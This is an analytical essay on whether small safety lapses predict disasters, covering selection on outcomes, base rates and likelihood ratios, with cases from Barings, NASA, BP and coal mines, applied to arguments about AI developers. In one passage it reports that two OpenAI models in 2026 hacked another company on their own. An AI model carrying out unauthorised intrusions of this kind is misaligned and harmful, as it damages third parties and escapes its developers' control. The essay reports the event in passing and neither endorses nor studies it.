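# Do small safety lapses predict disasters? The problem of studying only the firms that failed

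## The inference from small lapses to disasters, and the firms it leaves out

A safety lapse is a breach of a safety rule, promise or procedure that does little or no harm at the time. Examples include a skipped inspection and a safety report that a company promised but never published. Outsiders often learn of these lapses only after a disaster, when investigators search the firm's records and find a series of them.

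Investigators find a trail of earlier warnings so often that it has become a standard observation about disasters. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes missed signals and dismissed alerts as common findings after a catastrophe. Its examples include both lost space shuttles, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the Paddington rail crash in London. Choo (2008), in *Organizational disasters*, argued that most such disasters "incubate" over long periods while errors and warnings pile up. One of Choo's cases is the London merchant bank Barings. In a mid-1994 report, its internal auditors objected that Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, was in charge of both making and processing trades. Senior executives saw the report, but nobody separated the two jobs, and by the following February about $1 billion of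 unauthorized trading losses had bankrupted the bank.

Some writers on AI draw conclusions about the future from this pattern. AI developers have had lapses too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a key safety report, in apparent violation of its public promises, as Nolan and Kahn reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025). *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points to fields such as air traffic control, where people know that minor malfunctions can combine to cause a catastrophe. It concludes that companies that continue despite their own warning signs are the wrong ones to trust with superintelligent AI. *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, a post on the Effective Altruism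 Forum, cites Anthropic's past conduct as a reason to worry that it is "very unclear what they would do when it matters most."

### The argument and its missing premise

Laid out in steps, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Firms that had disasters had earlier lapses.
2. This AI developer has lapses.
3. So this developer is likely to fail when safety becomes costly.

The conclusion is about a costly threshold, a point at which keeping a safety commitment would mean losing money, time or market position. OpenAI may have reached one in July 2026, after two of its models hacked another company on their own. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that experts think OpenAI's own policy may have required it to pause development of the models.

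Both premises can be true without the conclusion following. Barings had lapses before it collapsed, but it also had a payroll department, and having a payroll department doesn't suggest that a firm will collapse. Lapses are different only if they are rarer among firms that did not fail. The argument usually leaves this third premise unstated, and disaster histories cannot support it because they include no such firms.

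Paté-Cornell (2004), in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, warned that "failure stories do not provide a complete picture", since an organization that catches a problem in time rarely has a visible incident. For example, a study of maintenance records for a popular airliner found that rare errors by maintenance crews sometimes caused the flaps and slats on the leading edge of the wing to drop on one side in flight. No accident followed, apparently because no drop happened at a critical moment, and the airline changed its procedure. If one had happened during takeoff, the same errors would probably be discussed at length in an accident report.

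The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio is a similar case. A year and a half before the Three Mile Island meltdown, staff at Davis-Besse temporarily misread the signals from a stuck relief valve, one of the things that also went wrong at Three Mile Island. They halted the sequence in time to prevent a meltdown. The National Academy of Engineering describes the incident as a prelude to Three Mile Island, but if the later meltdown hadn't happened, few people outside the industry would have reason to mention it.

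For the same reason, it helps to reserve the word "precursor" for an earlier event that raises the probability of a later disaster. The Academy's committee deliberately used the word more broadly, for anything that precedes and leads up to an accident. US nuclear regulators use a stricter definition. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, degraded equipment counts as a precursor if it raises the probability of damage to the reactor core by at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor at one in a thousand. A precursor may therefore almost never lead to core damage. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 74 precursors at American reactors from 2015 through 2024, and none of them ended in a damaged core. The regulators can set such thresholds because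 they have detailed models of how reactors fail. The Academy's committee thought a precise definition might be impossible for new technologies without quantitative risk analyses, and AI looks like such a technology.

### Two worlds with the same ten disasters

In a hypothetical industry of 1,000 firms, ten have a disaster over some period, and nine of those ten had lapses beforehand. Whether lapses help predict disasters here depends on how common lapses were among the other 990 firms. Two possible cases follow.

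| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster, earlier lapses | 9 | 9 |
| Disaster, no lapses | 1 | 1 |
| No disaster, lapses | 891 | 99 |
| No disaster, no lapses | 99 | 891 |
| Likelihood ratio: share of disaster firms with lapses ÷ share of other firms with lapses | 90% ÷ 90% = 1 | 90% ÷ 10% = 9 |
| Predictive value: share of firms with lapses that have a disaster | 9 of 900 = 1% | 9 of 108 = 8.3% |
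| Disaster rate among firms without lapses | 1 of 100 = 1% | 1 of 892 = 0.11% |
| Relative risk: disaster rate with lapses ÷ disaster rate without | 1 | about 74 |

A base rate is how common something is among all firms. The base rate of disaster is 1% in both worlds. The disaster histories leave out the base rate of lapses, which is 90% in world A and 10.8% in world B.

The ten disaster files are the same in both worlds, so a historian cannot tell the worlds apart by reading them more closely or by adding an eleventh disaster that also followed lapses. Even a small sample of the firms that had no disaster would help a great deal. Of twenty firms drawn at random from the 990, about eighteen would have lapses in world A and about two in world B.

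That check works with a small sample only because the two worlds differ so much. A weaker link requires a much larger one. Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, calculated how many people a study would need to detect a relative risk of 2 when 1% of those without the risk factor have the outcome. It would need over 5,000 if half the population has the risk factor, and over 14,000 if a tenth has it.

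Nine in ten disaster firms had lapses, but only 1% or 8.3% of firms with lapses will have a disaster, depending on the world. Confusing the two proportions is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) illustrates it with a California trial. The prosecution's expert put the chance that a random person would match the victim's description at less than one in 12 million, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched. The state's Supreme Court reversed the verdict in 1968 because, in a city of millions, several innocent people might match.

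Boettiger and Hastings also found that choosing cases by their outcome can create warning signs. They simulated animal populations under constant conditions, with nothing pushing them toward extinction, and picked out 266 that had collapsed by chance. Before the collapse, many of these showed rising variance and rising autocorrelation (each count resembling the last more closely), which ecologists use as early warnings. The signs were stronger than in the simulated populations as a whole, though the same process drove all of them. Some trails of lapses at companies surely do record a real decline, but a historian who studies firms because they failed runs the same risk of finding a pattern that the selection created.

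But suppose someone does the comparison and finds that the industry is world B. About 92% of the firms with lapses (99 of 108) still have no disaster, despite the relative risk of 74, because disasters are rare. The odds of disaster for a firm picked at random are 1 to 99. A lapse multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, 9, which gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, equivalent to the 8.3% in the table.

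Fanshawe and Fazel described the same arithmetic for predicting suicide, which has a rate below 1% in most populations. Raising a 1% risk to 10% requires a likelihood ratio of 11, raising it to 25% requires 33, and raising it to 50% requires 99. They doubted that predictors this strong exist. World B is already generous by their standards, since its odds ratio (a measure similar to relative risk, but computed from odds) is 81. They cited a review suggesting that the best machine-learning methods for predicting suicide might achieve an odds ratio of about 12.

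### Acting on a sign that is usually wrong

A regulator in world B can still have good reason to act on lapses. Suppose an outside audit costs one unit per firm and always averts the disaster. Auditing all 108 firms with lapses then costs 108 units and averts nine disasters, so the audits pay for themselves if a disaster costs more than 12 units. A reactor meltdown or a bank collapse would easily cost more than that, and the audits would be worthwhile even though 99 of them were unnecessary.

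The same sum for the 892 firms without lapses gives a break-even of 892 units, because only one of them was heading for a disaster. So in world B, if the harm from a disaster is between 12 and 892 times what an audit costs, it makes sense to audit only the firms with lapses. In world A the break-even is 100 units for both groups, so a harm larger than that justifies auditing every firm, and a smaller one justifies auditing none. People who think advanced AI could do enormous harm may therefore have a good case for precaution, but if AI development resembles world A, that case applies to every developer, and the record of lapses does not strengthen it.

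Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, gives the general rule. The likelihood ratio that justifies intervening equals the odds against harm, multiplied by the cost of intervening needlessly and divided by the cost of wrongly holding back. In world B the odds against are 99 to 1, and a likelihood ratio of 9 is just enough when wrongly holding back costs eleven times as much as a needless audit. (The eleven is the 12-unit disaster less the one unit that the audit would have cost anyway.)

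Each number in that rule depends on the precaution being considered. If the audit works only half the time, the break-even in world B doubles to 24 units. If the precaution is a pause in developing a flagship model, one unit is a very large sum. Fanshawe and Fazel describe a less expensive precaution in patient care. Knowing that a patient's risk has risen from 1% to between 5% and 10% can be useful, they argue, partly because a clinician can respond with safety planning, which costs relatively little. False alarms also do more harm as they accumulate. Paté-Cornell notes that people may shut off a fire alarm that goes off too often.

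Kaivanto argues that the general-purpose nature of the largest AI models rules out any credible estimate of how bad each of the two kinds of mistake would be. If so, nobody can calculate the break-even for an AI developer as one can for the imaginary firms above. Under the rule, though, anyone who calls for precaution because of a developer's lapses still has to believe something about the likelihood ratio as well as the size of the harm.

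### Accidents, misconduct and causes

The question "Do small lapses predict disasters?" combines three questions that can have different answers: whether lapses predict accidents, whether they predict later misconduct, and whether they cause either one.

The argument about AI developers starts from the first question but draws a conclusion about the second. Many of the histories behind its first premise describe accidents that nobody chose, such as a valve sticking or a wing breaking up. Its conclusion is about whether a company will choose to keep a promise that has become expensive. A firm might be careless with procedures, and so prone to accidents, yet stop work when its own policy requires it. Another might publish every report on time, since reports cost little, and still refuse to pause a product worth billions. It is also plausible that a company that breaks inexpensive promises will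 break expensive ones, but that claim needs evidence about how companies conduct themselves, not about accidents.

The third question affects what anyone should do about a lapse. Schooling and Jones (2018), in *Clarifying questions about "risk factors"*, separate factors that predict an illness from factors that cause it. Smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer. Yellow fingers would help a doctor identify people at risk, but cleaning them would not prevent cancer. Missing safety reports might be a similar sign that a company is under pressure to ship. If that pressure causes both the missing reports and the disasters, a regulator could sensibly use missing reports to decide where to send inspectors. A law that only forced companies to publish the reports would not reduce the danger, and might make it harder to identify the companies at risk.

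Conversely, a cause can be useless as a predictor. Foam from the external tank destroyed the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 by piercing the heat protection on its wing. Yet according to the National Academy of Engineering, observers had recorded strikes by loose foam on 65 of the 79 missions for which photographs existed. NASA could learn almost nothing from a foam strike about which flight would end badly. Schooling and Jones observe that a cause present nearly everywhere in a community may never appear to raise risk there. If every AI developer has lapses, we cannot learn whether lapses are dangerous by comparing AI developers with one another, and we would need other evidence to detect any dangers.

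A predictor can also become less accurate in a new population, because its correlation with the actual cause of the harm can change. Causes have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Doctors often have to recalibrate the Framingham score, a well-tested formula for the risk of heart disease, before it gives correct absolute risks in a new population. A likelihood ratio measured among coal mines or railways would need at least as much care before anyone applied it to a company that trains language models.

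## Disaster case histories and what they can establish

Most of what outsiders know about lapses before disasters comes from case histories. After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, investigators worked backward from each accident through the company's records. These histories can be very detailed, which is part of what makes them persuasive. But each one covers a firm that was studied because it had failed.

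### Choosing cases by their outcome

Selecting on the outcome means choosing cases because the result to be explained happened in them. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, illustrates the problem with a researcher who wants to know why countries A and B grew faster than countries C through G. The researcher is looking for something that A and B have and the others lack. Studying only A and B can show what the two have in common, but the researcher then has to assume that the other countries lack it.

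Geddes's clearest example was the claim that repressing labor helps an economy grow. Many scholars who studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico reached this conclusion because all five governments kept tight control over workers while their economies grew quickly. Some argued, plausibly, that a controlled workforce attracts foreign investment, and others that an export industry needs cheap and disciplined workers.

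To test the claim, Geddes first decided that it should apply to developing countries with capitalist or mixed economies, except rich oil exporters, very small countries and those that had spent more than a third of the period in civil war. Geddes then scored each country's labor repression from 1 (free unions and fairly frequent legal strikes) to 4 (for example, banned unions or severe violence against workers), and compared the scores with growth in national product per person from 1960 to 1982.

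| Countries compared | Relationship between repression and growth |
|---|---|
| The five usual success stories | None visible; all five scored moderately high on repression |
| Seven East Asian countries | Positive; repression accounts for 56% of the variation in growth |
| Developing countries in general | Slightly negative; repression accounts for 7% |
| Developing countries at least as advanced as South Korea | No linear relationship; repression accounts for 1% |

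Slow-growing countries repressed labor about as often as fast-growing ones did. The East Asian row shows how researchers can select cases by outcome without meaning to. Nobody picked those seven countries for their growth rates, but East Asia was growing at an average of 5.2% a year, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so picking countries from that region was nearly the same as picking fast-growing ones. Drawing a sample of companies from a regulator's accident files is a similar mistake.

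Geddes added that such a simple test could not show the claim to be false, since a real effect might emerge after adjusting for other differences between countries. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, had stronger doubts, partly because three of the seven East Asian countries appeared to be missing from the comparison of more advanced countries. They also thought that Chile, Argentina and Uruguay counted as evidence for the claim, because powerful labor movements had helped to cause the crises that led to both slow growth and repression. With those changes, they expected a substantial positive correlation to return. The re-test is therefore better evidence that the five success stories did not settle the question than that repression has no effect.

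Collier and Mahoney also pointed out that selecting on the outcome often hides a real relationship. In a made-up example, they plotted the performance of regional governments against the civic-mindedness of their citizens. Across all the governments, each extra point of civic-mindedness went with 0.77 more points of performance. Among only the high performers, the figure fell to 0.18. A government with apathetic citizens gets into the top group only if something else has raised its performance, so within that group performance appears to depend mostly on other things. Similarly, if firms with few lapses have disasters only when they are very unlucky, comparing severe disasters with milder ones could make lapses look unimportant even if they matter a great deal.

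A version of this error came before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The night before the launch, engineers worried that cold weather would stop the rubber O-rings in the booster rockets from sealing. Those discussing the launch compared the temperatures of earlier flights with O-ring damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later added the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. *Challenger* launched at a far lower temperature than any of these earlier flights.

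Most disaster histories have no range of outcomes to compare, because every case is a disaster. Collier and Mahoney call this the no-variance problem, but they objected to critics who dismissed all such studies because of it. A researcher can use these studies to eliminate explanations that don't fit or to discover new ones. Geddes agreed that they are ideal for working out the details of how something happened, but denied that they can test the theories they suggest.

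### Studying only survivors, and studying only failures

Business books tend to make the opposite selection, studying firms that survived. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, observed that managers learn mainly from firms that still exist. Risky practices can look good among survivors even if they are unrelated to performance among all firms. Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, explained that firms that take big risks tend to do very well or very badly, while cautious firms end up near the average. Many of the firms that do badly then disappear, along with the information about what they did.

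Suppose 100 firms gamble and 100 play safe. Half the gamblers gain $10 million each, and the other half lose $10 million each and go bankrupt, while the cautious firms break even. The average result is zero in both groups. But someone who surveys only the 150 survivors will find 50 gamblers who each made $10 million and 100 cautious firms that made nothing, and may conclude that gambling pays.

Someone who studies only the 50 bankruptcies will find that every firm gambled, and may conclude that gambling ruins companies. That is closer to the truth, since half of the gamblers failed and none of the cautious firms did. However, the bankruptcy files leave out the gamblers who got rich, and they would be the same if the 100 cautious firms had never existed. In that case every firm would have gambled, so knowing that a firm gambled would not help predict whether it would fail.

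The result therefore depends on which survivors we compare the bankrupt firms with. The 50 most profitable firms all gambled, like the bankrupt ones, so comparing those two groups would suggest that gambling has nothing to do with failure, while a comparison with the cautious firms would suggest that it explains failure completely. Among all 150 survivors, a third gambled, which gives gambling a likelihood ratio of 3. If safety lapses are a by-product of moving fast, and moving fast produces both triumphs and disasters, comparing a failed company with its most admired rival could hide a real danger.

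Denrell noticed the same overlap at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker described these founders as unusually persistent and good at winning support from skeptics. Denrell thought people would also need those traits "in order to fail spectacularly", because a bad idea loses much more money if its champion is stubborn and persuasive.

Denrell told Krakovsky that people tend to call a decision visionary if it turns out well and reckless if it turns out badly. A skipped review might likewise be called a lapse in the history of a failed firm and decisiveness in the history of a successful one, which can hide the fact that both firms did the same thing.

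The problem Denrell describes is that failed firms leave little evidence behind. A major disaster, though, produces a great deal of evidence, because investigators can demand emails and maintenance logs that would otherwise stay private. Outsiders rarely see such records from firms that had similar lapses but no disaster.

### Whether a disaster requires a lapse

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome never happens without it. Researchers can test whether a condition is necessary by looking only at cases where the outcome happened. Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, a Portuguese translation of a 1998 article, argues that the right way to do this is to collect such cases and check whether the condition was present in each. Cases without the outcome aren't needed, because a necessary condition can be present without the outcome happening.

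Dion applied this to another of Geddes's re-tests. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had argued from the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions that foreign military threats help to bring about social revolutions. Geddes looked at Latin American countries that had the social structure Skocpol's theory required, and searched for defeats in war that involved invasion or lost territory. Seven defeats were not followed by a revolution within 20 years. The one that was followed by a revolution was Bolivia's defeat in 1935, and the revolution came in 1952. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat.

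Whether these results count against Skocpol's theory depends on what it claims. If defeat is supposed to be sufficient for revolution, seven defeats without one are strong evidence against it. If defeat is supposed to be necessary, Dion points out, those seven cases are irrelevant, and only Mexico and Nicaragua matter, because they had revolutions without defeats. Sekhon (2004) argues in *Quality Meets Quantity* that the same data support the theory if it claims only that defeat makes revolution more likely.

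A rough calculation shows how that can be. Revolution followed one defeat in eight. Geddes listed nine countries, each independent for about 160 years, which makes about 70 periods of 20 years. Roughly 60 of those periods did not follow a defeat, and they contained two revolutions, or about one in thirty. The gap depends entirely on Bolivia, so it is weak support, but it is support. (Collier and Mahoney object that the test may not apply at all, since Skocpol had limited the theory to countries without a colonial past.)

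The argument about AI developers also concerns probability, since it holds that a developer with lapses is more likely to fail. Dion's defense covers a different claim, that no firm fails without earlier lapses. In the imaginary industry of 1,000 firms, the ten disaster files alone refute that claim, because one of the ten firms had no lapses. If all ten had had lapses, the claim would have survived, but the evidence for it would be weak. Even if a quarter of all disasters came without earlier lapses, there would be about a 6% chance that ten disasters all had them.

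A condition that is necessary for a disaster may be just as common in firms that never have one, in which case it doesn't help predict disasters. Anyone who wants to predict disasters therefore also has to study firms that haven't had them.

The defense works best for a lapse that was part of how the disaster happened. Leeson could hide his losses at Barings because he ran both trading and the back office. A trader may well need something like that arrangement to lose a fortune in secret, since an independent back office would probably notice. But a bank can collapse without it, for example through bad loans that its managers openly approved. A lapse is more plausibly necessary when the outcome is defined more narrowly, but the finding then applies to fewer disasters.

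The defense is much weaker for a lapse that only suggests a careless culture, such as a late safety report. A single disaster at a firm that filed its reports on time would show that late reports aren't necessary for a disaster. The broader claim that some sign of carelessness always comes first is almost impossible to refute, because investigators search a firm far more thoroughly after a disaster, and few large organizations could go through such a search without someone finding a lapse. The distortion that arises when people look harder for lapses in some firms than in others is called detection bias.

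### Following one lapse to the harm

Another defense of case histories is that they let researchers reconstruct the steps between a suspected cause and its effect within a single case, a method often called process tracing. Seawright describes an argument by the political scientists George and Bennett that attempts at controlled comparison almost always fail to meet its strict requirements, and that process tracing is more usable. The argument has some merit, since no two companies are alike in every respect but one.

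A single disaster can also provide more than one piece of evidence. If a stuck valve caused an explosion, the pressure readings should have risen before the blast, the valve should show certain damage, and the alarms should have gone off in a particular order. Investigators can check each of these, and any of them could prove the theory wrong. Collier and Mahoney accept that such checks strengthen causal claims, but deny that they overcome selection bias, because studying an unusual case more closely doesn't make it typical.

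Tracing works well for the lapse at Barings. An investigator can follow the losses through the accounts, see how Leeson hid them, and ask whether a separate clerk would have caught them. That could establish that the lapse contributed to the collapse without comparing Barings with another bank. It would not show how many banks in 1994 let a trader process his own trades and lost nothing. The foam strike on *Columbia* is an even clearer example, since investigators correctly identified it as the cause even though such strikes were common.

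A case history may be enough for someone deciding what to repair. A bank that learns how Barings collapsed has good reason to separate trading from settlement, whatever the base rate of collapse among banks that combine them, because the change costs little and closes off a known route to disaster. But predicting which bank will collapse next requires knowing that base rate.

Tracing a disaster back to a lapse is harder if the lapse was only a sign of carelessness. A late safety report doesn't make a refinery explode, so a historian has to show that the two had a common cause, such as pressure to cut costs. Sometimes there is good evidence for this, such as a memo showing that a manager took money from both equipment inspections and the team that wrote the reports to meet the same target. Without such evidence, the late report and the explosion may be unrelated. Even with the memo, we wouldn't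 know how many other firms came under similar pressure, filed late reports and never had an explosion.

Google's failure to publish a safety report when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro is a lapse of this second sort. The report would have described the model, but its absence did not change how the model worked. An argument that the missing report predicts a future failure therefore has to rely on claims about Google's priorities or habits, and a history of a refinery explosion contains no evidence about those.

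Collier and Mahoney also warn that close study of extreme cases can lead researchers to overrate the explanations they find. One of their examples is Michael Porter's study of ten nations that were already competitive in world trade or rapidly becoming so. Porter emphasized each nation's unique history and institutions. Collier and Mahoney suspected that his choice of nations had encouraged this conclusion, because anything that makes a whole economy competitive would vary little among ten competitive economies. Disaster histories could be misleading in the same way. A historian of a refinery explosion may focus on one manager's decisions and overlook the dangers of refining oil, which every refinery faces.

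### Warnings that build up

Some accident theorists would reply that the same pattern appears in very different disasters. The sociologist Barry Turner developed the idea that disasters incubate, which Choo later applied to Barings. In a 1976 article, Turner compared the official inquiries into three British disasters: the collapse of a coal waste tip onto a school at Aberfan, a collision between a train and a heavy road transporter at Hixon, and a fire at the Summerland leisure center. In each case, events that didn't fit people's beliefs about the dangers had built up for a long time without anyone grasping what they meant. Turner developed the theory further in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978).

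Turner's comparison helps rule out explanations. If similar misunderstandings preceded a landslide, a rail crash and a fire, nothing peculiar to coal mining can account for them. But Turner compared disasters only with other disasters, and his incubation period ends, by definition, with the event that sets off the disaster. An organization where warnings accumulated for years without a disaster would never count as having had an incubation period, so the theory cannot be used to estimate how often accumulated warnings end in disaster.

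Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) contains a better comparison because it follows the O-ring problem through the years of flights before the accident. Engineers found damage, analyzed it, judged the risk acceptable and recommended flying again. Each safe return made the next instance of damage easier to accept. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". The earlier flights did not end in disaster, and they involved the same organization and rocket design, which removes many of the differences that make other comparisons unreliable.

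The shuttle flights with O-ring damage allowed Vaughan to show how people came to accept a danger. They are much less helpful for estimating how often such acceptance leads to disaster, because they come from a single program, which accepted the damage repeatedly and lost one shuttle to it. Engineers in other organizations presumably also accept anomalies that never hurt anyone, sometimes with good reason.

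Vaughan expected to find that managers had broken safety rules under pressure to launch Challenger, but concluded that they had largely followed NASA's procedures. The "deviance" in her phrase "normalization of deviance" was mostly from what the engineers had originally expected of the O-rings. People often cite the idea as evidence that small breaches of the rules lead to large disasters, which isn't quite what she found. Someone counting NASA's rule violations in 1985 could have missed the problem entirely.

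Vaughan later studied air traffic control, where people train to notice small errors and correct them before they grow. Small errors are routine there, and nearly all end with a controller putting an aircraft back on course. This adds an organization that was not chosen because it had a disaster, but it differs from NASA in so many ways that comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of any one difference.

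## Industry-wide inspections: how common lapses are where no disaster followed

Regulators sometimes inspect most of an industry at once, including firms that have never had a disaster. Their findings can supply the base rate of lapses, which disaster histories leave out. American oil refineries and coal mines have unusually complete records, and each industry has a company whose violations became notorious after an explosion killed its workers.

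### Refineries

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 170. Two years later the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, began a national program of refinery inspections. Inspectors checked whether refineries followed OSHA's process safety standard, a set of rules for preventing large releases of dangerous chemicals.

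OSHA's *Refinery NEP First Year Inspection Results* reports 348 process-safety citations at 14 refineries, or about 25 each. After the program ended, *OSHA's Refinery & Chemical National Emphasis Programs* (Marshall, 2012) gave a lower average of 11.2 citations per inspection.

Part of the gap may come from counting inspections instead of refineries. Marshall's breakdown adds up to 1,017 citations, which implies about 91 inspections at 11.2 citations per inspection. In 2010 the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organization, reported that OSHA itself had inspected or still had to inspect 67 refineries. The 91 presumably include repeat visits or inspections by state agencies. The same citations would average about 15 per refinery if spread over 67 refineries.

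We can't tell from either average how many refineries had no citations. OSHA's first-year figures cover refineries where it had finished an inspection and issued citations. Marshall's table also gives an average for chemical plants, which counts only inspections that led to citations, according to a later slide. If the refinery average also leaves out inspections without citations, and there were 30 of them, the true average would be about 8, and a quarter of the inspections would have found nothing.

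OSHA also exempted from the inspections 23 refineries in a voluntary program for employers who agree to exceed its rules. If those refineries were safer, the inspections make lapses look more common than they were across the industry. Even so, lapses clearly weren't limited to refineries that had exploded.

The citations varied widely in seriousness. Marshall's examples include 23 unresolved findings from a 1996 hazard study, a temporary patch, never properly reviewed, over a hole in a pressure vessel, and an investigation report that omitted its start date. A simple count gives them all the same weight.

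OSHA's published results cover only the citations, and nobody seems to have counted how many of the inspected refineries later had a major accident. The best-known case is Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington. Washington State cited it in October 2008 for 17 serious process-safety violations, then dropped 14 of them after negotiating with the company. In April 2010 a fire there killed seven workers. Yet the original 17 citations were fewer than the average of 25 at the first 14 refineries.

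Accidents serious enough for a federal investigation were much rarer than citations. Safety+Health's *A 'significant and disturbing trend'* reported in 2010 that refineries accounted for nine of the 18 accident investigations then open at the Chemical Safety Board. That is a large share for an industry of about 150 plants, but even if each accident was at a different refinery, about 94% of refineries had no accident under investigation.

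### Who gets inspected, and how thoroughly

Comparing the refinery program with OSHA's earlier inspections illustrates detection bias. According to Marshall, accidents, complaints or referrals prompted 73% of OSHA's process-safety inspections before 2007. OSHA planned nearly all of the later refinery inspections in advance.

Suppose 100 refineries all have the same lapses, and 11 of them have accidents for unrelated reasons. Inspectors visit those 11 and only four of the others, so 73% of their visits follow an accident. Their files will then record lapses at every refinery that had an accident, and at just four of the 89 that didn't. Anyone who treats the files as complete will calculate a likelihood ratio of 22 (100% ÷ 4.5%), when the true figure is 1.

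The number of citations also depends on how thoroughly inspectors look. A refinery inspection in the national program took about 1,000 hours, compared with 25 for an average OSHA inspection, and inspectors worked through lists of set questions. Process-safety inspections before 2007 had produced 2.3 citations each, about a fifth as many as the refinery inspections. The earlier figure also covers other kinds of plants. Much of the difference probably comes from the extra time and the lists, since refineries in 2007 are unlikely to have been five times as careless as the plants OSHA had inspected before.

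### BP's share of the flagrant violations

Since so many refineries had citations, the worst violations might distinguish companies better than citations overall. The Center for Public Integrity analyzed OSHA's refinery records from June 2007 through February 2010 and counted 851 "willful" violations, which OSHA defines as showing "plain indifference" to safety or intentional disregard for it. BP's refineries in Texas City and Toledo, Ohio, accounted for 829 of them, or 97%.

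| Company | Citations | Willful violations | Willful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP (two refineries) | 862 | 829 | 96% |
| Sunoco | 127 | 8 | 6% |
| ConocoPhillips | 119 | 4 | 3% |
| Citgo | 101 | 2 | 2% |

BP had about seven times as many citations as Sunoco, but about 100 times as many willful violations. This suggests that the severity of violations distinguishes companies much better than the number of citations does.

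Some of that gap, though, comes from how OSHA inspected BP. The 97% figure combines the national program with a separate inspection of Texas City, in which OSHA spent six months checking whether BP had kept an agreement it made after the explosion. According to Truthout's *OSHA safety violations at BP's US refineries endanger employees' lives*, OSHA found 439 new willful violations there. Marshall's figures for the national program evidently leave this inspection out, because they imply about $7 million in penalties for the whole program, while OSHA proposed $87 million for Texas City alone.

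OSHA's counting rules widened the gap further. OSHA can penalize each instance of an "egregious willful" violation separately, and 760 of BP's citations had that label. The same fault on 50 valves could therefore produce 50 citations at BP but only one at a refinery that OSHA judged less harshly.

The explosion also made it easier for OSHA to label BP's violations willful. OSHA officials told the Center for Public Integrity that BP had so many egregious violations because it failed to correct the kinds of problems behind the 2005 accident, even after OSHA pointed them out. A refinery with the same faults but no explosion and no agreement with OSHA could more plausibly claim that it hadn't known about them. Because OSHA recorded these violations after the explosion, they aren't evidence that willful violations predict one. They are better evidence of whether BP repaired faults after promising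 to. BP later agreed to pay $50.6 million for breaking the agreement, the Center reported in *BP to pay record fine, spend $500M to upgrade Texas refinery* (2010).

BP's Toledo refinery is a fairer comparison because it had not just had a disaster. OSHA found that BP had corrected problems in one part of the refinery but not in another. It proposed a $3 million fine, nearly 40 times the program's average penalty per inspection. So BP was probably worse than its competitors, though by less than the 97% figure suggests.

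Looking only at willful violations would also have missed Anacortes, where Tesoro's 17 citations were for serious violations rather than willful ones. BP did have another disaster in April 2010, when a blast on an offshore drilling platform killed 11 workers, but that was in a different part of its business. The blast can count as evidence that refinery violations predict disasters only if we want to predict disasters anywhere in the company, not just at a refinery.

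### Upper Big Branch and other coal mines

On April 5, 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia coal mine owned by Massey Energy. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal mining regulator, issued 515 citations and orders there in 2009.

Another Massey mine, Ruby Energy, had a higher total, 573 citations, according to Sunlight Foundation's *Upper Big Branch Mine Had Most Serious Citations Among Massey-owned W. Va.* (2010). NPR (2010) found a similar pattern of safety problems at nine other Massey mines. Inspectors wrote nearly 80,000 citations at underground coal mines nationwide in 2009, according to IRE, an organization of investigative journalists.

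The Sago mine, also in West Virginia, had a comparable record before 12 men died there in January 2006. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sago raises red flags for mine oversight* reported 208 citations at the mine in 2005. Davitt McAteer, a former MSHA official, thought the record should have caused alarm because so many of the violations were serious and the total had tripled in a year. But he had also seen other mines with "as many or nearly as many violations."

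A fair comparison has to allow for exposure, the amount of activity in which a lapse could have occurred. A federal *Fatality and Injury Summary* reports that Upper Big Branch's employees worked about 482,000 hours in 2009, so the mine's 515 citations come to about 107 per 100,000 hours. CDC's *Coal Operator Mining Facts* implies about 92 million hours of underground coal work nationwide in 2008, which would put the national rate at roughly 87. That estimate is probably somewhat high, since it combines two years and leaves out surface workers at underground mines. Still, the mine's citation count looks much less extraordinary given its size.

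Inspection time matters as well, because inspectors spent 180 days at Upper Big Branch in 2009. MSHA's figures from late 2007 adjust for this by dividing serious violations by inspectors' hours. In International Longwall News' *Repeat offenders named and under review*, the national average is 6.19 serious violations per 100 inspector hours. Performance Coal, the Massey subsidiary that ran Upper Big Branch, had a rate of 187% of that average. (The article describes its percentages as amounts *above* the average, but they fit its other numbers only as percentages *of* the average.)

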